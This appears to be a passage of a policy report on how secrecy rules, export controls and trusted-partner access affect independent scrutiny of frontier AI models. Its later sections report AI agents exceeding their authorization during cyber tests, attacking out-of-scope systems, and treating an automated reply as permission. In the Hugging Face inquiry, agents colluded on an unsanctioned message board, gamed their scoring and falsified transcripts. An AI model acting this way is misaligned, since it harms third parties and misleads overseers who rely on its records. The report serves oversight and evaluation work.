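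Even a neutral state law can be invalid if it controls how a contractor does federal work. In 1956, the Supreme Court held that Arkansas couldn't require a construction company to get a state license before building on an Air Force base. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement should be enforceable for a commercial service. But if a model ran only on a military base in Illinois, the developer could cite the Arkansas case to argue that the state can't require a filing before the developer does federal work. AB 1405 could face the same objection if California used it to try to stop the Pentagon from hiring an unregistered auditor.

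The broader dispute over preemption has little to do with military secrets. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). The order does not itself preempt state law, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, so the administration would need further agency action or a court ruling to override state laws. In early 2026, the consultancy ML Strategies saw no public sign that the department's new AI Litigation Task Force had acted against any specific state law.

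Congress could decide by statute what states can demand from these developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September 2026, AB 1405's digest still described SB 53 as existing law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still listed New York's transparency rules as taking effect on January 1, as of the site's October 24 check.

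### Clearances for state officials

The federal government can give state officials access to classified information through a program under the Department of Homeland Security, set up by Executive Order 13549, which Obama signed in 2010. A federal agency must sponsor the official. Access is normally limited to information classified Secret or below, although the sponsor can approve a higher level for an official with a demonstrated need. A governor can receive access without a background investigation after signing a nondisclosure agreement, but can't pass that access on to staff.

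OES is an obvious place to use the program, since it already works with federal agencies on emergencies. The Pentagon could sponsor two or three OES specialists and show them an incident report from a military network. The specialists could then tell OES whether they thought the commercial model had the same fault.

California can't demand this. The sponsoring agency decides whom to put forward, and the federal government decides whether they need the information. A cleared OES official who learned of a serious flaw couldn't put the details in the annual report or share them with uncleared colleagues. If the attorney general wanted to sue, the state would need unclassified evidence or a court procedure that the federal government accepted. The program could help the state understand a risk without giving it much power to act.

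### Employees who know classified facts

An engineer with a security clearance may be the only person able to tell the state that something is wrong. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

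An employee who sues must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

That protection may fail when the report contains classified facts. SB 53 restricts what employers may do, but California cannot authorize a disclosure that federal law forbids. An engineer who emailed a Secret test result to the attorney general could lose her clearance and face federal prosecution, whatever her motives. Her employer could argue that it dismissed her for mishandling classified information rather than for raising a safety concern. Courts rarely second-guess the government's decision to revoke a clearance, and she couldn't do the job without one.

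The act's own limits weaken her position. The act, including its whistleblower rules, yields to federal law and to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it. The danger she reports also may not count as a catastrophic risk if it comes from lawful federal activity. Illinois has similar whistleblower rules without the contract clause, but they can't authorize the disclosure either.

She has some safer choices. SB 53 protects a report to a manager or a federal authority, so she could take the classified details to a cleared supervisor or to the Pentagon's inspector general through a secure channel. A separate federal law protects many employees of defense contractors who report substantial dangers to public safety to an inspector general or Congress, though it creates no new right to reveal classified information. The anonymous reporting system that SB 53 requires inside large companies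 would be a poor place for such details, because its reports go every quarter to officers and directors, some of whom may have no clearance.

She might also give the attorney general only unclassified facts. For example, she could report that the company had deployed a substantially modified model without a transparency report, or that its system card contains a safety claim the company has reason to doubt. If the existence of the military version were unclassified, the state could start asking questions without receiving the test result. She would need careful legal advice first, because even a short description might reveal more than she intended.

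## Why are academic and foreign researchers shut out first?

The engineer in that example could read the classified test because she is a US citizen and her employer needed her to see it. Many academics and foreign evaluators meet neither condition. They can also lose access to unclassified models, because export controls depend partly on nationality.

### Who can get a clearance

Only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance, and they can't apply on their own. An agency or cleared employer must request one for work that requires access to classified information. A university lab or nonprofit evaluator also needs an agency or cleared contractor to sponsor it. A professor who wants to check a system card out of scientific interest usually has no sponsor, even if she is a citizen.

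The industrial security rule has a narrow exception for non-citizens, the Limited Access Authorization. A non-citizen can get one only if they have an unusual skill that is urgently needed for a specific government contract, and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. The authorization covers information only up to Secret and excludes Restricted Data, intelligence information and anything the government hasn't approved for release to the person's home country. A French specialist in model internals might get one to help repair a Secret system, but she couldn't use it to check the National Nuclear Security Administration's weapon questions or a model trained on intelligence reports.

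Markings on the documents narrow access further. NOFORN means no foreign national may receive the information, while REL TO lists the countries that may receive it. A British official with a British clearance could read a test report marked for release to the United Kingdom, but not the same report marked NOFORN. Agencies can also put NOFORN on some controlled unclassified information (CUI).

The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the academic field. In recent years, roughly 60 percent of US computer science doctorates have gone to people on temporary visas, according to National Science Foundation surveys. That leaves at most about 40 percent of new graduates who could be eligible, and some of those are permanent residents, who can't get a clearance either. The share among AI specialists may differ. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that among researchers behind leading 2022 AI conference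 papers who worked at US institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and some of these people have since naturalized.

| Researcher | Classified information | Unclassified technology under export control |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen at a university | Possible with a sponsor and a need to know | Ordinarily yes |
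| Permanent resident | Only under a Limited Access Authorization | Ordinarily yes |
| Doctoral student on a visa | Only under a Limited Access Authorization | Depends on nationality and the technology; may need a license |
| UK AISI evaluator in London | Only if the US government releases it to the UK | Depends on the technology; may need a license |

### How export controls reach unclassified models

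*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that export law has long covered unclassified software, source code and non-public technical data. The law also applies within the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so a professor may need a license to show a controlled file to a foreign doctoral student. Permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign persons under this rule.

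On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied these powers to two commercial models. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cyber defenders. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the Commerce Secretary ordered the company to obtain a license before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

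Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order that covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter cited two legal grounds, neither of which requires the product to be classified. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown analyzes both in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

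Mayer Brown considers the order novel for three reasons. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring such use under the law. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from all countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. S&P Global (2026) reported that the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to.

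Sources disagree by a day on how long the suspension lasted because the government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, but Anthropic restored access on July 1, after 19 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes those 18 days as a negotiation "outside of public view".

Outside researchers had little chance to check either side's case in the meantime. Officials had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. An academic could have tested that claim by giving Fable 5 and the other models the same task, but Fable 5 was unavailable. UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, could no longer use the released version either.

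On June 26, the Commerce Secretary granted the government's first exemption, which let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a license. It also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A Canadian engineer at a listed company could therefore use the model again, while an American professor at an unlisted university could not.

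Foreign institutions waited longer for access. The original ban had also cut off cyber defenders at international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5 for domestic and international partners. In the *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), Australian researchers had already asked their government to respond.

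### Who are the trusted partners?

The federal review under Executive Order 14409 also gives trusted partners early access to covered models. OpenAI did something similar in June, before the review's framework was finished. It limited GPT-5.6 to a small group for about two weeks and gave the government the group members' names.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, said roughly 100 organizations had access in August. Her figure doesn't separate partners by developer, so it may combine several lists. She found no published criteria for joining and argued that researchers, smaller companies and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate a place.

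Published accounts describe the partners as major US companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They name no university or independent AI safety group. The government has refused to release the names, so one could still be on the list, but the stated purpose of early access gives little reason to expect it. Infrastructure operators get access to repair their own systems, while safety researchers want to find faults in the model and tell other people about them.

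The testing that comes before partner access also seems to exclude outsiders. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a colleague comments that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A university could then at least see whether it could qualify. The criteria would help academics more if independent testing counted as a qualifying function.

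### Did Britain and the EU lose access?

UK AISI kept much of its access in 2026, but Anthropic released one major model without letting the institute test it first. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had kept from UK AISI before launch, although comparable American organizations had access. Anthropic later told the institute that no organization outside the United States had the model. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, some British officials suspected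 that the US government had asked for this restriction, but this is unconfirmed. In the same period, OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had made a broader request, asking the two companies to hold new models back from the British testers until the United States had tested them. The reported reason was to make sure US systems were secure first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). None of these accounts cites a law or a classification decision, but a company that wants government contracts and quick approval of its next model still has reason to agree.

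The administration withdrew the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). By December, the institute had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). No public report shows whether the institute received Mythos 5.1.

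The EU's position is harder to establish because two bodies are involved. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but TNW reports that the agency didn't have Mythos 5.1. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes developers as reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Published reports don't show that any developer formally refused it a model in 2026, or that the office tested one.

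The uncertainty has spread beyond Europe. A South Korean official told MLex that Washington's influence over releases had caused unease among national AI safety institutes.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has a legal power that UK AISI lacks. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it require documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if those documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

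These powers cover models that a company places on the EU market. A model offered only to approved American organizations may fall outside them, so withholding Mythos 5.1 from Europe could also have kept it from the Commission.

The act's national security exclusion covers AI systems that companies or governments supply or use *exclusively* for military, defense or national security purposes. A commercial model sold in Europe therefore remains covered by the act even if the Pentagon also buys it. A version built only for the Pentagon is probably excluded, and if nobody offers that version in the EU, the Commission has no authority over it anyway. The exclusion refers to AI systems, while Articles 91 and 92 concern general-purpose models, so its effect on a military model is debatable.

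A US secrecy rule could still block a valid request about the commercial version. If the Commission asked for test results that the NSA had classified, the developer could not lawfully hand them over without US permission. An export order like the one in June could also forbid the Commission's staff to use the model. The Commission can't make the US government grant permission or an export license, so the developer would have to break US law, risk a European fine, or withdraw the model from the EU.

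### Does the fundamental research policy help?

American academics have relied for four decades on National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1985 and later administrations reaffirmed. It holds that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If the government needs to control federally funded fundamental research for national security, it should do so by classifying it. The government may restrict unclassified research of this kind only where a statute provides for it.

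The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as distinct from proprietary research, industrial development and product use. Most work inside a company on a closed commercial model therefore falls outside the definition. A developer's published paper on how its models reason looks more like fundamental research, but the directive's ban on extra restrictions applies only to federally funded work.

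If a professor with a federal grant studies a commercial model through its ordinary interface and is free to publish, her results are probably fundamental research, and her foreign students can work on them with her. But that doesn't give her a right to use the model. The export regulations have their own exemption for fundamental research, which covers technology that arises from the research, not controlled technology released to researchers so they can do it. In June, the professor could have published everything she had already learned about Fable 5, but she couldn't have run another test.

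Deeper access can weaken a researcher's claim that her work is fundamental research. Suppose a developer offers her grey-box access, such as next-word probabilities and fine-tuning, on condition that it can review her paper. Under the export regulations, her work can remain fundamental research if the developer checks only for its own confidential information or for patent problems. If the contract lets the developer block publication of her findings, the work may lose that status, and she may need an export license before her foreign students can see any controlled technology the work produces.

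## Is the security gained worth the scrutiny lost?

A rule that keeps a professor or a British tester away from a model may also keep out a foreign intelligence service. Whether the added security is worth the lost scrutiny depends on what that service could do with the information, whether the rule is what stops the service from getting it, and what the professor or tester would have found.

### What could a thief do with each secret?

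The weights are the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can neither recall nor repair the stolen copy. The model's training to refuse harmful requests also offers little protection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defense think tank RUSI, cites research in which a light form of fine-tuning undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The thief still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

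A competitor that steals training methods still needs data, chips and engineers to build a model. But the methods may help with every model it builds afterward, while stolen weights lose value as better models appear.

Details of the safeguards can help people who haven't stolen anything, because anyone with an account can try a leaked way past a filter. The developer can usually repair the filter, so this kind of secret doesn't stay valuable for long unless the same method works on other companies' models.

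A published test score gives an attacker less information than a full transcript of the test. If UK AISI reports that a model can break into a well-defended network, criminals learn which model to try, and a rival government learns how advanced the developer is. But neither learns how to carry out the attack, which the transcript might show.

Secrecy can also make a test better. The AI Security Institute explains that working out in detail how someone could cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about methods and threat actors. Unlike people who write public benchmarks, government testers can draw on what intelligence agencies know about a weapons program.

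### How much protection do secrecy rules add?

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published a scale of protection for model weights in 2024, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. Each of the five security levels (SLs) corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets
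- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders
- **SL4:** standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies
- **SL5:** top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies

RAND considered attackers ranging from one person with a budget of up to $1,000 to about 1,000 experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its advice to developers included storing weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, watching for insider threats and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks. A company can do all of this without classifying anything, and the simulated attacks bring in more outsiders.

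Government help matters most at the highest security levels, where a company has to withstand a state's best hackers. In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest that agencies share intelligence with developers and offer them penetration testing and staff vetting. A developer with defense ties may get this help more easily.

It is harder to show that secrecy rules themselves make companies secure. Mitch and colleagues reviewed seven American security regimes, including the rules for contractors that hold classified information and the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause. They concluded that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security:

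- The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose.
- Some scanning tools for payment card security missed known faults, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.
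- Delays in approving cloud services led some federal agencies to use unapproved ones.

Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which regime produced the best security because too little information about companies' performance is public. Their study therefore gives no evidence on whether contractors under the classified rules lose fewer secrets than similar companies outside them.

The strictest of their proposals for AI would combine inspections and government penetration tests with incident reports, whistleblower protection and public naming of companies that break the rules. They rate this option highest for security and expect it to burden industry the most. Rules tied to federal business would protect less, since a developer could avoid them by not selling to the government. A developer could avoid the requirements in defense contracts the same way.

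### The case for military-grade protection

Arnold (2025) would go further in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an essay for the national security outlet War on the Rocks. A political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, he doesn't argue for it lightly. He thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI developers, and commercial companies can't defend themselves against a determined state. Secure data centers take years to build, while models improve within months.

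Arnold proposes regulating models in three tiers of risk. Low-risk models would face little regulation. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and carry out safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, the government would audit data centers, staff would need clearances, and the models and the methods for building them would be state secrets.

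His evidence includes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, and a way to reconstruct a small model's structure from its hardware's power consumption. These are good reasons to improve buildings, hardware and staff vetting, but weaker reasons to hide safety results, because such attacks don't depend on information in a system card.

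Arnold's intermediate tier largely preserves that distinction. His top tier raises more concern about outside scrutiny. He wants independent computer scientists to help decide which models belong in each tier, but he doesn't explain who outside the government would check the safety claims about a high-risk model.

### What has leaked so far?

Hurel and colleagues collected several public cases of theft, suspected copying and accidental exposure. The information did not come from a published safety test in any of the four cases below.

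| Case | What got out | How | Would classification have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The full weights, which appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent | Meta sent the model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions | Probably, but most of the researchers would have had no access at all |
| Google's AI data centers | Allegedly, trade secrets about the hardware and software used to train models | US prosecutors accused a former employee of taking them | Perhaps, through vetting and need-to-know |
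| OpenAI and DeepSeek | Possibly some of the abilities of OpenAI's models | OpenAI suspected the Chinese company of copying them through automated queries | No, as long as OpenAI sold access to the public |
| An Anthropic contractor | Guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning | The contractor left a folder open to anyone | Perhaps, but a password would have been enough |

LLaMA poses the most serious problem for anyone who favors outside access, because Meta lost control of the weights by sharing them with researchers. Meta could have let the researchers use the model without downloading it. In the Google case, the public details don't show whether the alleged theft allowed anyone to rebuild a model.

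Developers may have suffered worse thefts that they haven't noticed or announced. The public cases mostly support ordinary precautions, such as limiting who can copy a file, and don't show how often spies succeed.

### Outside evaluators can be a weak point

Every evaluator with special access gives an attacker another target. Hurel and colleagues studied this risk through consultations and three late-2025 workshops, which together reached 39 experts. Google supported the work.

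Giving outside evaluators access to a model creates several security risks. An attacker could steal an evaluator's password, send the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on its answers. An account that stays open after a test gives the attacker more time. If the account has permission to alter the model, an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor. Even without a break-in, an evaluator could carelessly leave a list of successful ways around the model's safeguards in an unprotected folder.

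A trusted partner's credentials can be valuable to attackers. In 2025, hackers stole the digital keys that connected Salesloft's AI chatbot to other companies' Salesforce accounts and used them to take large volumes of customer data. An evaluator with access to several frontier developers would be a similar target.

The team rated how much each type of access contributes to each threat. Some of its ratings are:

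| What the evaluator can reach | Stealing the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

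Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, and prompting and test results as among the least risky. They call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats remain theoretical. They recommend matching the protection to the access, for example with accounts that expire automatically, and do not conclude that developers should shut evaluators out.

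Outside testing caused a different problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

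UK AISI also had an incident on July 28, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* attributes most of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI was using configurations that ordinary customers can't buy, which makes the consequences more serious when a test goes wrong.

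Irregular, a private firm that tests models' cyber skills, also reported that models had gone beyond their test boundaries. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI responded by reviewing its procedures for third-party testing, focusing on higher-risk evaluations. If developers become more cautious about such tests, outsiders may get fewer chances to run them.

These incidents are a strong argument for better isolation during tests, but a weaker one for secrecy. Any laboratory with no internet connection, classified or not, would have prevented the Anthropic incident. Developers' own tests can fail in the same way, since the attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

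UK AISI also disclosed its mistake. By late October, it had published an incident report, an account of its security changes and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Other testers could use these to check their own systems.

### What did outside testers find?

In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI described the results that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI found two previously unknown security faults. By combining these faults with a technique for hijacking the agent, its testers could control the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day.

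UK AISI focused on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. OpenAI had already tested both products, so the outside teams found problems it had missed.

**The Hugging Face inquiry.** After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at its offices over three visits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

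About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks, which the test's designers hadn't intended. The agents then looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

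The researchers also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Every case they saw was small, but auditors depend heavily on such records, so the finding matters even to people who don't study this attack.

The repeated visits improved the work. When the team pointed out in its second draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set and invited the researchers back. On the last visit, the researchers also corrected a misunderstanding about the messages.

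OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, however. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure and its planned fixes. For commercial reasons, it allowed the report to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable.

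METR also wants future investigators to find the root causes of the behavior. They would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged it and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

In pre-release tests published in September 2026, UK AISI examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the scope of a security exercise. The tests were run in a simulation, with the filters meant to block such activity switched off. Astra completed an attack on the simulated software supply chain, meaning code that other people would later use, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

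The testers then rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

OpenAI's system card, by contrast, presents Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take excessive access or get around controls in realistic browsing and office settings.

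Both sets of results could be accurate, since a model might behave better in most office and coding work but worse in a cyber exercise without filters. UK AISI also warns that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A customer who wants to use Astra for security work needs both results, because the system card alone would have been much more reassuring.

On December 1, UK AISI published results from its hardest simulated network, which has strong defenses and no way in planted on purpose. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

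Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats that UK AISI published with the results. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Readers can therefore see that the result doesn't prove that AI can break into any company.

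The publication was of practical use to defenders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used it to urge organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and take legacy systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. The centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, admitted that none of the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But the test gave organizations a reason to follow the advice sooner.

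Outsiders also publish reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case.

In UK AISI's first report on AI trends, from December 2025, testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general bypass rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A developer that claims its safeguards are improving can cite that figure, which is more credible because the developer didn't produce it.

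### What would the public know if this work had been classified?

The public would still have heard about the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim disclosed it. OpenAI's part in it might have stayed secret, along with the number of agents, their apparent purpose and their tampering with transcripts. Test designers elsewhere might not have learned that impossible tasks could push agents toward cheating.

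Under classification, OpenAI could still have repaired ChatGPT Agent if the engineers responsible had clearances, but companies building similar agents would have missed the warning. Readers of the GPT-6 Astra system card would have had its favorable account and no outside result to compare it with.

The decision to publish the December network test results is harder to judge. British officials could have issued the same advice without the results and briefed the operators of power plants and hospitals in private. Attackers would have learned less about which models to use. But thousands of smaller organizations would have heard only that the danger was urgent, with no evidence to help them decide how much to spend on protection.

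Even under classification, an agency can release an unclassified summary, but agencies have published none for any model in the federal review.

American security agencies accept that many facts about incidents can be shared. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing. The agencies advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with those organizations' incident responders. They also recommend independent external auditors. Their advice on informing the public is more cautious. According to the National Law Review, they advise developers to share information publicly when and where the law or other rules require it.

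### Why the two sides are hard to compare

Officials can't easily prove the security benefit of secrecy, even if it is large, because nobody can observe a theft that secrecy prevented. If a developer's weights never turn up abroad, the classified rules may have stopped a spy, but it may also be that ordinary security did, that no one tried, or that someone stole the weights unnoticed. Still, one theft of a very dangerous model could do more harm than years of outside reports could prevent.

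The benefits of scrutiny are easier to see, which can make them look larger than they are. The published findings are also a selected sample. Hurel and colleagues report that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but its blog posts from those years name only a handful. The unpublished results may be duller or more alarming than the published ones.

Governments also choose which findings to publish. In July 2026, even after the administration reportedly asked CAISI to stop publishing, UK AISI's website carried a CAISI finding that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed leading closed American models in cyber skills. The finding may be correct, but if the public sees only results of this kind, it will get a flattering picture of the American models.

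Developers often choose the evaluator as well, which can affect what gets published. Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that this worry influenced their judgment during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Published reports may understate some problems because an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, though one seeking attention or funding has a reason to overstate them.

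### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Neither the total security gained nor the total scrutiny lost can be measured, so it makes more sense to judge each kind of information separately. Secrecy is most useful when an attacker could act on the information directly and the developer couldn't undo the damage, and least useful when the information shows only that a problem existed, how serious it was or whether anyone fixed it.

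Test scores are the hardest information to sort into what should be published and what should be withheld. A broad result, such as a model's success in every completed run of a network test, helps defenders and gives attackers no instructions. A score for each step of building a weapon could reveal which steps the model makes easier, or what a classified test measures. Agencies could publish the broad results and withhold the scores for individual steps.

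Whether to keep attack details and incidents secret depends on timing. A bypass that still works should stay secret until the developer fixes it, but other developers with the same weakness need a private warning. Once they have all fixed it, there is much less reason for secrecy.

The table below compares withholding each item from the public with releasing it. An evaluator may still need to see some of the items that should be withheld from the public.

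| Information | What secrecy protects | What scrutiny loses | On balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A great deal: a thief gets the model permanently and can remove its safeguards | Little if evaluators can still test the model, much if they can't | Keep secret from the public |
| Training methods | Much: a rival can use them for several generations of models | Checks on claims about filtered data and undisclosed training runs | Keep the recipe secret; publish a general account |
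| Attack details | Much until the developer repairs the fault, and longer if other models share it | Other developers' chance to find and fix the same weakness | Warn affected developers privately; delay publication |
| Test scores | Usually little, but more when detailed scores reveal dangerous steps or the contents of a classified test | The means to check a system card, and evidence that defenders can act on | Publish broad results and their caveats; withhold sensitive detail |
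| Incident facts | Little once the incident is over, apart from techniques and victims' private data | Lessons for other developers and testers, and a check on the company's own account | Publish the scale, cause and response |
| Review outcomes | Very little, unless the outcome points to a fault that is still open | Knowledge of whether a review took place, what it concluded and whether the developer responded | Publish, with a short delay if a fault needs repair |

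## What happened when cleared outsiders reviewed secret technology before?

The US government has previously given outsiders security clearances so that they could examine something secret and report on it publicly. It did this for a cipher in 1993 and for its nuclear weapons plants from 1989 onward. Citizens' groups have also fought for access to the security files of civilian nuclear plants, with less success.

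### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

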